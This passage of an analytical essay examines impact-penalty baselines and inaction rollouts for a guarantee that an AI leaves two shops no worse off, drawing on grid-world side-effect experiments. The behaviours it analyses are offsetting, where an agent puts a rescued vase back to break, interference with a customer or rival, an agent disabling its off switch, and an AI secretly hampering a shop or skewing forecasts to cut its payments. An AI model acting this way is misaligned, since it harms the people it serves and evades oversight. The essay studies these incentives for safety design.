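This works because the minimum can never exceed Vᵢ(s′), and an agent that follows the default policy gets exactly Vᵢ(s′) for every task, so no other policy can earn more. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues capped their bonus with the same kind of minimum, but they used each party's value at the start instead of the value that would have remained by default.

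In a version of Sushi where interfering meant taking a longer route, the filter reduced interference from an average of once per episode to zero. Krakovna and colleagues also tried a neural network that only approximates the value of future tasks, as larger worlds would require. With this network, the filter cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The filter did not weaken the protection against side effects in a test where the agent could push a box irretrievably into a corner. The approximate version caused 0.22 side effects per episode with or without the filter.

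The filter does not assume the default is good. Doing nothing may lead to bad outcomes, but Krakovna and colleagues don't count them as side effects, because the agent did not cause them. This is a serious limitation for someone who hopes a guarantee will protect them from bad luck.

### A rival opens a second shop

Suppose A and B each earn 10 when the AI starts work, and B then opens a second shop. The new shop takes customers from A, whose income falls to 7, while B's rises to 15. B would have opened the shop even without the AI. For simplicity, suppose also that both incomes would have been the same without it.

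The table gives the total shortfall under two sets of fallbacks. The starting-state fallbacks are 10 for each shop. The other fallbacks are what each shop would have if the AI had never acted, which is 7 for A and 15 for B.

| What the AI does | A | B | Shortfall from the starting state | Shortfall from "had the AI never acted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps B from opening the second shop | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
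| Moves 3 from B to A | 10 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The guarantee creates an incentive to interfere under the 2020 definition because doing nothing is the worst of the three options when measured from the starting state. Doing nothing would be the best option if the baseline were a world without the AI. If the designer treats the guarantee as a constraint, the AI must hamper B or find 3 for A somewhere else to meet the floor of 10.

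The AI does B's ordering and pricing, so it could easily hamper B by giving B a gloomy sales forecast, ordering stock late for the new shop or setting prices there too high. B might never find out why the shop failed.

Sometimes a payment can't solve the problem. If the second shop brought B only 2 more, A would have 7 and B would have 12, a total of 19. No division of 19 gives both A and B at least 10, so without money from outside, the AI could keep its promises only by preventing the expansion. A and B together would then be 1 richer, but their customers, who are not the AI's principals, would go without a shop they wanted to use.

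Besides setting the floor, the fallbacks affect how the joint income is divided. Suppose the AI does help after the expansion and raises the joint income from 22 to 24. Splitting the surplus equally gives each shop 12 with the starting-state fallbacks, but gives A 8 and B 16 with the fallbacks of 7 and 15. The starting-state fallbacks give A 4 more, which is half the sum of A's loss of 3 and B's gain of 5. A then has more than it earned before B became a stronger competitor.

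Interference may not always be a fault. If a fire were about to cut A's income to 7, both shops would probably want the AI to put it out, even though this would formally be interference unless it were part of the AI's task. The fire differs from competition because B has a good claim to open a shop, but nobody has a claim to see a fire burn. A floor fixed at 10 gives the AI the same reason to act in both cases. The principals can do better by making fire prevention one of the AI's tasks without also asking it to prevent competition.

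Chance complicates the alternative. Suppose B has a 50% chance of opening the second shop. Without the AI, A would earn 8.5 on average, but a fallback of 8.5 is wrong whether or not B opens the shop. If B opens it, the AI has to raise A's earnings by 1.5, and some of the incentive to hamper B returns. If B does not, the AI may let A earn 1.5 less than it would have without the AI. Krakovna described a similar problem on AXRP, in which a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. She wants to compare the AI's effects with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average. Researchers can do this in a simulation by reusing the random seed, but Krakovna does not know how to do it in the real world.

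The shops' case is easier because anyone can see whether B has opened a second shop. They could agree on a fallback for A of 7 if B opens one and 10 if it doesn't. This works only if B's decision does not depend on the AI. If B expanded only because the AI advised it, A would still be earning 10 without the AI, so the loss of 3 should count against the AI. Turner's dilemma applies here too, since a guarantee that ignores all of B's decisions lets the AI harm A through its advice to B. But if the guarantee counts all of them, the AI has a reason to hold B back.

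### A floor that A has outgrown

In the four-year example from the first section, A would have earned 10, 11, 12 and 13 without the AI. A floor of 10 does not protect this growth, which totals 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The AI could leave A with 10 every year, pass the 6 to B, and truthfully report that A had never fallen below its starting income. A two-sided measure would even give the AI a reason to prevent A's growth.

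The fixed floor was too high under competition and is too low under growth because it stays at 10 while A's prospects without the AI change. If the shops count in money, inflation may also reduce what the 10 is worth. At 3% inflation, 10 will buy after ten years only about what 7.4 bought on the first day.

### The fixed floor as insurance

Despite these faults, a fixed floor has the advantage that everyone can check it. For the inaction baselines in the first Sushi experiment, Krakovna and colleagues needed a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. In their 2020 experiments, they estimated this from the agent's own experience, and assumed that nothing would change wherever the agent had not yet tried doing nothing. The results were similar to those with an exact model, but the test worlds had only a few squares. Two shops arguing over what A would have earned have no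 exact model, and each has a reason to favour the estimate that suits it.

A fixed floor also means A doesn't have to prove what caused a loss. If income falls from 10 to 7, A receives 3, whether the cause was a rival, an illness or a mistake by the AI. A small business might value that certainty more than a fairer fallback it could never enforce. This insurance is the best argument for the starting state. But a promise that covers losses the AI did not cause should be called an income guarantee. Calling it a promise that nobody will be worse off for taking part is misleading, because A can be paid for losses that taking part didn't cause, and can get nothing even if taking part cost it 3 a year in lost growth.

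Someone has to fund the insurance. If B pays the 3 after opening its second shop, it has 12 instead of the 15 it would have had without the AI. Joining has then made B worse off, so B does best to leave the service before expanding. A premium agreed in advance is fairer, because neither shop knows yet which will need the money. If each shop has a one-in-six chance each year of losing 3, the premium must average 0.5 per shop per year. In a year without a loss, a shop that earns 10 keeps only 9.5, so the floor holds after the premium only if the AI adds at least 0.5 to each shop's income.

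The shops can't insure each other against a loss that hits both. If a recession cuts both incomes to 7, they have 14 between them and need 20, so the missing 6 has to come from savings, an outside insurer or the company that provides the AI. Shops that expect to decline also have more reason to sign up for a floor at today's income than shops that expect to grow, so the premium will have to rise.

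Whoever pays the claims has a reason to prevent them. This is useful when it leads an insurer to ask for smoke alarms, but an AI that had to cover A's losses while carrying out B's orders would have a reason to keep B from growing. A separate fund should therefore pay the claims, and the AI's reward should not depend on how much the fund pays out.

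## Fallbacks based on the AI never having acted, and the incentive to undo

If A's fallback is what A would have had without the AI, no insurance fund is needed, because the fallback drops when A has bad luck that the AI didn't cause. The AI doesn't have to compensate A when B opens a second shop, and it has no incentive to keep the sushi from the customer, because B would have opened the shop and the customer would have got the sushi without the AI.

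A baseline in which the AI never acted leaves out everything the AI has changed, including whatever someone asked it to change. An AI may therefore collect the reward for a task once, then incur a penalty at every later step for as long as the change lasts. Once it has the reward, it can reduce the remaining penalty by undoing its own work, which is why this baseline leads to offsetting. Tong and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly because it does not penalize the effects of one action several times.

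### A rescued vase goes back on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting in a grid world called Vase, with the same training and scoring as in Sushi. A vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for movement itself. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

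An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the initial inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off the belt, collect the 50, and put the vase back on to break. If the agent removes the vase at step 4 and then stays put, it incurs a penalty on most of the 16 remaining steps. If it instead puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 9, the penalties largely stop. The agent keeps the 50 either way, so it loses no reward by putting the vase back, and even a small β makes doing so worthwhile.

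The results depended on the deviation measure. A discounted measure reflects how many steps the agent needs to reach a state, while an undiscounted one reflects only whether the agent can reach it.

| Deviation measure, with the initial inaction baseline | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Offsets | Does not offset |
| Relative reachability, one-sided | Offsets | Does not offset |
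| Relative reachability, two-sided | Offsets | Offsets |
| Attainable utility, one-sided | Offsets some of the time | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, two-sided | Offsets | Not tested |

Every two-sided measure led to offsetting. In the baseline world the vase eventually breaks, and after that the agent can't reach any state with a whole vase. An agent that has saved the vase can still reach those states, and a two-sided measure penalizes that gain as heavily as a loss, so it penalizes the rescue itself.

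A one-sided measure ignores the gain, but the rescue also makes states with a broken vase harder to reach. The vase is already broken in the baseline world, while the agent that saved it would have to put it back on the belt and wait. If that takes 5 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the reachability of such a state is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, instead of 1. The loss of 0.05 is small, but it recurs at every step, and the agent can remove it without giving up any reward. Without discounting, states with a broken vase are equally reachable from both worlds, so taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty and leaves nothing to offset. Krakovna and colleagues think the mixed result for one-sided attainable utility probably arose because the learning process failed to converge.

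Without the discount, the measure assigns no penalty to any harm that the AI could reverse, even if it never does. For example, if the AI locked A's stock in a storeroom and kept the key, the penalty would be zero.

The starting-state baseline did well in Vase, since the vase was whole at the start, and so did the stepwise baseline.

Some one-sided measures also led to offsetting, which is the important result for a no-worse-off guarantee. This happened because relative reachability counts being able to easily reach a state where the vase is broken as valuable. A guarantee counts only the principals' welfare, so saving the vase causes a loss only if some principal is better off when it breaks.

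### The door on the way to the shop

Lindner and colleagues attribute the offsetting in Vase to a gap in the reward. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. But the reason for doing the task is often a consequence of completing it, which in this case is that the vase stays whole. Nobody can assign a reward to every consequence, and those without one count for zero. If the agent is penalized for such a consequence, no reward balances the penalty.

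Sometimes, though, an AI ought to undo what it has done. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Had the agent never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase whole, so the initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door behind it. The stepwise baseline doesn't, which is why Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial one.

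Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the state the agent undoes is a means to the task or its goal. An open door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent can close it and still do the shopping. An unbroken vase is the goal of the other task, so breaking it defeats the task's purpose. The initial inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline encourages neither, so they considered the problem unsolved.

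They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, to decide which effects the AI may undo. If the task is to reach a certain goal, the AI should leave alone whatever the goal causes, and it may undo the rest. They acknowledge that this does not yet cover tasks without a distinct goal. Ordering and pricing for two shops is such a task, since it starts again every week. The rule also protects too many effects. If the AI leaves the rescued vase in a doorway where someone will trip over it, the danger is an effect of reaching the goal, so the rule would forbid the AI to move the vase.

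The harm from undoing an action also depends on how much time has passed. Naiff and Goel point out that the initial inaction baseline favours reversing past actions as far as possible, regardless of the harm this may do. They think short-term offsetting is often useful, as with the door, and that even unwanted offsetting may do little damage if it comes soon. Reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions based on it.

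Suppose A would earn 10 a year without the AI, and the AI finds a supplier who saves A 2 a year, so A now earns 12. Because of this saving, A signs a long lease on a larger shop, which costs 2 a year and brings in 3 a year from selling more of the cheap goods, so A earns 13. If the AI then cancels the arrangement with the supplier, A loses the saving of 2 and the extra sales of 3 but still owes the rent. A is left with 8, which is 2 less than if the AI had never acted, because the AI can't undo the lease A signed in response to its action. A welfare floor at 10 would rule out this reversal, whereas a penalty on the change of supplier would encourage it.

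### A fire that never happened

Suppose A and B each earned 10 when the AI started work. Without the AI, a fire would have left A with 2. The AI noticed the faulty wiring in time, and A has since grown and would now earn 12 even if the AI stopped. B would earn 10 with or without the AI. A's fallback under the initial inaction baseline is 2.

A two-sided measure would put the deviation at 10 if A earned 12, and the AI could reduce it by ruining A. A one-sided welfare floor gives the AI no such motive, because the shortfall is zero whether A earns 12, 5 or 2. But for the same reason, the floor does nothing to stop the AI from taking the benefit back. In the impact literature, an agent with no motive to undo a benefit will usually leave it alone. An AI that divides a joint income has to choose some division, and the fallback is part of the calculation. If there are 30 to divide, the equal split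 of the surplus gives:

| A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the AI never acted) | 10 | 18 | 11 | 19 |
| 12 (the AI stops now) | 10 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

With the fallback of 2, A receives 1 less than it would earn on its own, and B receives 5 more than with the fallback of 12. The AI has still honoured its guarantee to A, who receives 9 more than the guaranteed amount. Under other rules, the AI could take back far more. If it maximized B's income while leaving A at least 2, A would get 2 and B would get 28.

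The first division has some merit because it leaves both shops 9 better off than in a world without the AI, so they share the whole benefit of the AI's existence equally. Before the fire, A would surely have agreed to pay something to avoid losing 8 of its 10. It seems a little self-serving for A to treat the 8 that the AI saved as its own once the danger has passed.

Still, A has a strong reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "no agreement position" in contract theories of morality as the situation to which people return if they fail to agree. The fire never happened, so A can't return to it. If the shops fail to agree tomorrow, A will earn 12. That is more than the 11 it would get by staying, but if it leaves, the shops' combined earnings fall from 30 to 22. The first division can therefore last only if A can't leave or doesn't realize that it could earn 12 alone.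 An AI that handles A's orders and prices may know that figure long before A does.

The fallback should rise from 2 over time anyway, since A would probably have rebuilt after the fire. Suppose A would have earned 2 in the first year, 6 in the second and 12 in the third. With 30 to divide each year, A should then receive 11, 13 and 16. If the contract fixes the fallback at 2, A receives only 11 each year, so from the third year on it pays 5 a year for the rescue after the benefit has ended. But the correct figures depend on how quickly A's insurer would have paid and whether its customers would have come back, and nobody can observe either.

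With several principals, even a one-sided floor can give the AI a motive to undo a benefit. Suppose that after the fire A's customers would have gone to B, which would then have earned 14. Because the AI prevented the fire, B earns 10, which is 4 below its fallback. The AI can make up the difference by moving 4 from A to B or, if it can't move money, by sending A's customers to B. In the division of 30, the fallbacks of 2 and 14 give A only 9 and B 21. A is then compensating B for the profit B would have made from the fire. Few people would think B had a claim to that profit, but the fallback includes it because it reproduces the whole world without the AI.

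### Abilities the AI should give back

In the four-year shop example, A's lost skills left it able to earn only 5 alone in year 4, compared with 13 if the AI had never acted. This loss was an unrequested by-product of the AI's service, as the open door was of the shopping trip, and here the incentive to return to the baseline is welcome. Under a guarantee, that incentive becomes a duty to restore what A has lost. The AI could let A place some of the orders itself, keep records that A can use without the AI, and help A retrain. Under the initial inaction baseline, the AI must restore enough for A to earn 13 alone.

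A floor on A's current income does not create this duty. With 30 to divide and a fallback of 13, A receives 16.5, which is above the floor for as long as the AI keeps working, however little A could earn without it. Any shortfall appears only after the service ends, when the AI is no longer there to help. The guarantee therefore has to apply the floor of 13 to A's stop-now value as well as to its income.

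Even then, a past benefit can hide a loss. In the fire example, suppose that A would now earn 15 alone, instead of 12, if its skills had not declined. The AI has cost A 3 a year, but A's stop-now value is still 10 above the fallback of 2, so there is no shortfall and the AI has no duty to restore the skills. After one large benefit, the AI could let A's abilities decline for years without breaking its promise. To prevent this, the guarantee has to assess the lost skills separately from the rescue.

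The causal rule from Lindner and colleagues would not help here. A's skills decline because the AI does its ordering, which is the AI's task. The decline is therefore an effect of the task's success, and a rule that protects all such effects would protect it too. For a guarantee, it makes more sense to ask whether the principal wants to keep the effect, since A wants to keep its undamaged shop but would like its skills back.

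Naiff and Goel's warning still applies. If A has let its buyer go and turned the buyer's office into a showroom, suddenly having to do its own ordering again would be expensive. A may also be happy never to do it again. The AI should therefore offer to restore A's abilities and let A decide. It should make the offer early, before A has reorganized its business to do without them.

### Gauthier's proviso and the absent partner

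Philosophers have tried a similar baseline in bargaining theory. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, set out to derive moral rules from a bargain between rational people, which required a starting point. He rejected the economist James Buchanan's proposal, the outcome if people do not cooperate, and John Harsanyi's threat point, roughly what each would get if they carried out their threats. Either starting point can reward someone for having taken advantage of others. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, observes that any unfairness in the initial position is likely to carry over into the outcome.

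Gauthier's answer was a condition he called the proviso. He took it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people may take unowned things if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. I worsen your situation if you end up with less than "the outcome that you would expect in my absence", so failing to improve it does not count. Using my absence as the point of comparison is close to the version of the initial inaction baseline in which the AI never turns on.

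The proviso is weaker than a no-worse-off guarantee, since it prohibits a loss only if someone else profits from the interaction. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) discusses Gauthier's example of two people who fish in the same river. The one upstream kills many of the other's fish by dumping waste in the water. This does not violate the proviso, because the polluter is no better off than if nobody lived downstream. Similarly, if an AI's carelessness left A worse off by 3 a year and nobody gained from it, the AI would break a no-worse-off guarantee, but nobody would violate the proviso.

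In the fire case, the verdict depends on whose absence we imagine. Without the AI, A would have 2, so a share of 11 does not worsen its situation. If B were absent but the AI still prevented the fire, A would have 12, assuming the AI adds nothing to the later income of a shop that works alone. A's share of 11 is less than that, while B receives 19 instead of the 10 it would have in A's absence. B therefore gains through an interaction that worsens A's situation, which the proviso forbids. Comparing each shop's share with what it would have in the other's absence seems the better reading here, because the shops are the ones bargaining and the AI keeps none of the money.

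Lehning objects that Gauthier does not have the parties agree on the initial position. Lehning thinks the theory would be stronger with two agreements, one on where the bargaining starts and another on how to divide the gains. The shops could agree on a starting point before anyone knows whose wiring is faulty. If each is equally likely to be the one the AI saves, a never-acted fallback gives a shop either 11 or 19, and a stop-now fallback gives it either 16 or 14. The average is 15 in both cases, so a shop that dislikes risk would choose the stop-now fallback. It would prefer a fixed fallback of 10 each even more, because both shops would then get 15 for certain.

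Hubin and Lambeth raise another difficulty with judging people's conduct against their absence. Someone worse may take their place. They imagine two slave owners, one cruel and the other crueller. If the less cruel owner were absent, the other would own his slaves, so by Gauthier's test the less cruel owner does not worsen their situation. An AI provider could use the same defence. Suppose that without the provider's AI, A would have signed up for a worse service that left A with 6. The never-acted fallback is then 6 instead of 13, and the provider can keep its promise while leaving A much poorer than if A had used no AI.

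Their criticism that matters most for choosing a fallback is that Gauthier leaves unclear how long an absence we should imagine. If we imagine that the other person never existed, the test is too weak. A child would not exist without its parents, so a parent would have to treat a child terribly before the child counted as worse off. If we imagine that the other person is absent only for the moment, the test can be too strong. Suppose two people have often helped each other and now compete for the same object. The loser would have done better had the winner been away that day, and the winner may enjoy having beaten a rival, so an ordinary victory could violate the proviso.

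A's fallback is 2 under the long absence, in which the AI never acted, and 12 under the momentary absence. Under the long absence, an AI that has rescued A can later do A a great deal of harm without leaving it below its fallback. The momentary absence prevents this because it includes the benefit of the rescue in A's fallback, but it also fails to count any harm the AI has already done.

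## Fallbacks recomputed at each step, and losses that arrive later

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the AI's action with doing nothing for a single step, so both worlds in the comparison include everything the AI did earlier. With this fallback, the AI has no reason to stop B from opening a second shop, and it can't treat A as still owing something for the fire it prevented.

### One penalty for each action

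Turner and colleagues designed this baseline so that the agent would never be penalized for doing nothing. In Sushi, that removes the reason to interfere. The customer would still have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing for that step, so the agent receives no penalty for the loss.

In Vase, the agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, in the same step that brings the reward of 50. From the next step on, the comparison world also contains a rescued vase, so the agent receives no further penalty, and putting the vase back doesn't reduce its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight versions of the penalty with this baseline, and all did well in both worlds. The deviation measure still mattered in a third world, where the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner. Unreachability failed there with every baseline, because it gives the maximum penalty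 for any irreversible move, however small.

Turner and colleagues tested the attainable utility penalty in five grid worlds, changing one design choice at a time. The table omits two tests, one involving a crate and the other a person in the agent's way. Every version in the table passed both.

| Version of the penalty | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't block the pallet |
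|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, two-sided, with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline, two-sided, without rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline, one-sided, with rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Initial inaction baseline, two-sided, with rollouts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline, two-sided | No | Yes | No |

The version without rollouts also differed from the others in that it learned to choose actions by trial and error, while they planned ahead with a perfect model.

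The baseline remained in use. In January 2025, Tong and colleagues chose it for their agent in the world of vats, with the one-sided penalty

(1/N) · Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|.

Here ∅ stands for doing nothing, and each Qᵢ estimates how much reward the agent could later collect under one of N randomly generated reward functions. In one layout, the trapped person's vat stood near an empty one, and a single blow would break every vat next to the agent. The agent took a longer route to a square from which it could free the person without breaking the empty vat. But a vat breaks in the same step that the agent strikes it, and the trapped person never moves, so this world doesn't test delayed harm. The penalty that Overman and Bayati proposed in 2026 has a similar structure.

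### A vase dropped from a tower

The simple stepwise comparison fails when harm arrives later than the action that causes it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. At the step when the agent lets go, the vase is intact both in the actual world, where it is in mid-air, and in the comparison world, where the agent still holds it. At every later step, the vase keeps falling whether or not the agent does anything, so a broken vase becomes the default outcome and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

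Inaction rollouts correct this. The vase breaks in the forecast from the actual state but not in the forecast from the baseline state, so the agent is penalized when it lets go of the vase.

Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts at a single later step. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, using what they call the rollout value:

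RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(s₊ₖ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The state s₊ₖ is the one the world would reach from s after k steps of inaction, and Vₓ is its value according to source x. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average over the whole forecast. The penalty is the value-difference measure from before, with rollout values in place of current values:

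d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s)).

In a world without randomness, a program can compute the rollout value step by step, because RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(I(s)), where I(s) is the next state if the AI stays idle. (The paper prints this formula with an extra factor of 1 − γ on the last term, which is inconsistent with the sum it gives.) The off-switch world has randomness, so Krakovna and colleagues have no results for the stepwise baseline there.

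Suppose, for example, that a source of value is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. If the vase lands five steps after the drop, the rollout value falls by γ⁵, which is 0.95 when γ is 0.99. If it lands after 100 steps, the value falls by only 0.37, or by less than 0.0001 if γ is 0.9. The choice of γ therefore determines how much of a delayed harm the penalty counts.

An example from Turner and colleagues shows how much a one-step comparison can understate an action's effect. An agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within the first two steps, and the penalty tracks only how long the agent could stay on. An agent that does nothing in the first step can still disable the switch in the second, so it loses almost nothing by waiting. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is therefore only 1. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be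 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that they used in their experiments. Without rollouts, their agent left the switch alone only when the penalty's weight was above 1, and at those weights it never finished an episode by reaching its goal.

### A car with no reason to brake

Rollouts penalize the agent when it sets a harm in motion, but they give it no reason to prevent the harm afterwards. For example, the agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop is penalized for the broken vase whether or not it then closes the door.

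Krakovna's example of a car at a red light has higher stakes. The agent earns a reward for driving from A to B along a straight road, where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent does something. When the agent accelerates, it is penalized for the collision immediately, because in the rollout an idle agent hits the pedestrian. By the time the car nears the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default outcome. Driving on then adds no further penalty, and braking doesn't cancel the earlier one.

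To illustrate the incentives, suppose the trip is worth 50, the delay from braking reduces that value by 1, and the penalty for the collision is 30. The measure is one-sided.

| What the agent does | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Drives through the red light | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Brakes, then drives on | 50 − 1 = 49 | 50 − 1 − 30 = 19 |
| Never sets off | 0 | 0 |

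A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the collision carried a penalty of 60, the stepwise agent would stay at home, although it could have made the trip safely. No penalty weight makes it drive and then stop at the light. A two-sided measure makes things worse because it also penalizes braking, which changes the default outcome.

The agent would brake if the measure gave credit for gains as well as penalizing losses. Accelerating would add a penalty of 30, braking would earn a credit of 30, and the safe trip would be worth 49 again. The agent couldn't gain overall by creating dangers and then removing them, because each credit would only cancel an earlier penalty. But such credits are risky when the penalty measures the AI's own abilities, since an AI could earn them by disabling its off switch. They are less risky when the penalty measures how well off the principals are.

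### Four good years and a loss of 11

For A, the harm already in motion is the decline of its skills. Suppose the guarantee uses the simple stepwise fallback, without rollouts. Each year, the AI then has to pay A at least what A could earn that year if the AI stopped now, and it always pays 1 more than that minimum.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's income that year if the AI stops now | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 31 |
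| What A receives from the AI | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 35 |
| A's income if the AI had never acted | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 46 |

The AI passes the test every year, yet A ends up 11 poorer than if it had never used the AI. Each year's fallback already includes the decline so far, so the yearly test misses a loss of 15, the difference between the bottom row and the top one. The AI's four extra payments of 1 make up only 4 of that loss.

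A shop that looked only one year ahead would never want to leave, but one that looked further ahead would leave after the first year, because it could earn 27 alone over the remaining three years and only 24 by staying. A year later, the shop would earn 14 either way. In the last year, A does better by staying, since it earns 6 instead of 5. The longer A relies on the yearly comparison, the more sense it makes to stay with the AI.

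### Adding up the steps

Rollouts would have detected this in the first year, because they compare A's four-year total if the AI stops after the current year with the total if it had stopped a year earlier.

| The AI stops after | A's income over the four years | Total | Change due to the latest year of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 | 46 | – |
| 1 year | 11 + 9 + 9 + 9 | 38 | −8 |
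| 2 years | 11 + 10 + 7 + 7 | 35 | −3 |
| 3 years | 11 + 10 + 8 + 5 | 34 | −1 |
| 4 years | 11 + 10 + 8 + 6 | 35 | +1 |

The first year of service looks like a gain of 1 for A and is actually a loss of 8. The changes add up to −11, the whole difference between 35 and 46, and this holds for any figures. Write Tₖ for A's total if the AI acts for k years and then stops, and Dₖ = Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁ for the change due to year k. Then

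D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ = Tₙ − T₀,

because every total between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Now suppose a rule forbids the AI to take any step with a negative D. The totals can then never fall, so T₀ ≤ T₁ ≤ … ≤ Tₙ. Whenever the AI stops, A has at least the total it would have had if the AI had never acted.

The stepwise and initial inaction baselines thus give the same total once rollouts cover the full period and both gains and losses count. The red-light agent behaved badly because its penalty ignored gains. Here, a penalty that counts only losses would total 8 + 3 + 1 = 12, more than the 11 that A loses, because it omits the gain of 1 in the last year.

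The rule protects A better than a floor at the never-acted total does, because it also rules out falling below any total reached along the way. Over three years of the fire example, A would have earned 2, 6 and 12 without the AI, a total of 20. With the fire prevented, A could earn 12 a year alone, a total of 36. A floor at 20 would let the AI take back 16 later. Under the rule, A's total can't drop below 36 once the AI has prevented the fire. If the AI is to take anything from A in return for the rescue, it has to do so in the same step, just as the agent in Vase receives its penalty in the same step as its reward.

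The rule also sets a minimum payment for each year. Let pₖ be what A receives in year k, and let Fₖ be the total A could earn alone after year k if the AI stopped then. The step's change is Dₖ = pₖ + Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁, which can't be negative, so the AI has to pay at least Fₖ₋₁ − Fₖ. In the example, F falls from 46 to 27, 14, 5 and 0, so the minimum payments are 19, 13, 9 and 5, which total 46.

The first payment is large because it covers both the 10 A would have earned alone that year and a fall of 9, from 36 to 27, in its prospects for the next three years. On the same basis, the second payment is 9 + 4 and the third is 7 + 2. The fourth covers only the 5 A would have earned alone that year. The compensation for dependence is 9 + 4 + 2 = 15, which is the amount the yearly test missed.

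As with the one-sided penalty, the AI has to apply the rule to each principal separately, so that B's gains can't hide A's losses.

### How far the forecast has to reach

Naiff and Goel warn that a forecast must be long enough to include an action's delayed effects. The shops can work out how much A would lose with a shorter forecast. The table shows the smallest payments that pass the test for each rollout length, in years, counting the current one.

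| Years in each forecast | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 31 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 37 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 42 |
| 4 | 19 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 46 |

A forecast that covers three of the four years still leaves A worse off by 4. The first year of service causes most of the loss because it lowers A's income in every later year, and a shorter forecast misses more of the loss from that year than from any other.

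Even the four-year forecast leaves out everything after year 4. In the earlier plan, the AI's last year counted as a gain of 1 only because the calculation stopped at the end of that year. If that year also reduced what A could earn alone from 5 to 4 in each of the following ten years, it would leave A worse off by 9 overall. The forecast should therefore run for as long as the effects of dependence last, which may be long after the contract ends.

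Forecast errors matter less if the forecasts stay the same between steps. The forecast of what A could earn alone after year 1 is used twice, as the result of the first year and as the starting point for the second. If the AI uses 27 both times, any error in that figure cancels out of A's total. If it uses 27 to settle the first year and then revises the figure to 24 before the second, the smallest second payment falls from 13 to 10, and A ends up with 43 instead of 46. An AI trying to minimize its payments to A therefore has an incentive to be optimistic about A's prospects at the end of each year and pessimistic at the start of the next.

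The rule should therefore carry each closing figure forward as the next opening figure. The whole calculation then depends on the first-day forecast of 46, so that forecast deserves the most scrutiny. Events that the AI did not cause need an exception. If a rival takes some of A's customers, the shops should lower both the opening figure and the never-acted total, since otherwise the AI would again have a reason to interfere with the rival. The shops therefore still have to agree on what the AI caused, which the stepwise comparison had seemed to make unnecessary.

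When chance affects incomes, the rule can protect only A's average total. If no step lowers that average, given what everyone knows at the time, the average at the end is at least what it would have been without the AI. As with the two medical treatments, A can still be harmed in some cases even when the average is good.

### A jump without a landing

Forbidding every negative step also rules out some good plans. Lindner and colleagues criticize inaction rollouts because they assume the agent will do nothing more after its current action. An agent that is about to jump can't include its landing in the forecast. The red-light agent is in the same position. If the rule forbade every harmful step instead of charging for it, the agent could never accelerate, because an idle agent in a moving car would hit the pedestrian. (Inaction can be dangerous in itself, as in a moving car, which raises the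 separate question of what "doing nothing" should mean.)

Shop A also needs jumps. Moving its stock records from paper to a database might take a week. If the AI stopped halfway, A would have neither usable paper records nor a working database, so the rule would forbid the AI to begin.

The same thing can happen with money. Suppose the shops earn 24 together each year and B always receives its fallback of 10, which leaves 14 for A. After four years, A has 56, which is 10 more than the 46 it would have without the AI. But if the AI stopped after the first year, A would have only 14 + 27 = 41, which is 5 less than without the AI. The steps are −5, +1, +5 and +9, and the rule rejects the plan because the first step is negative.

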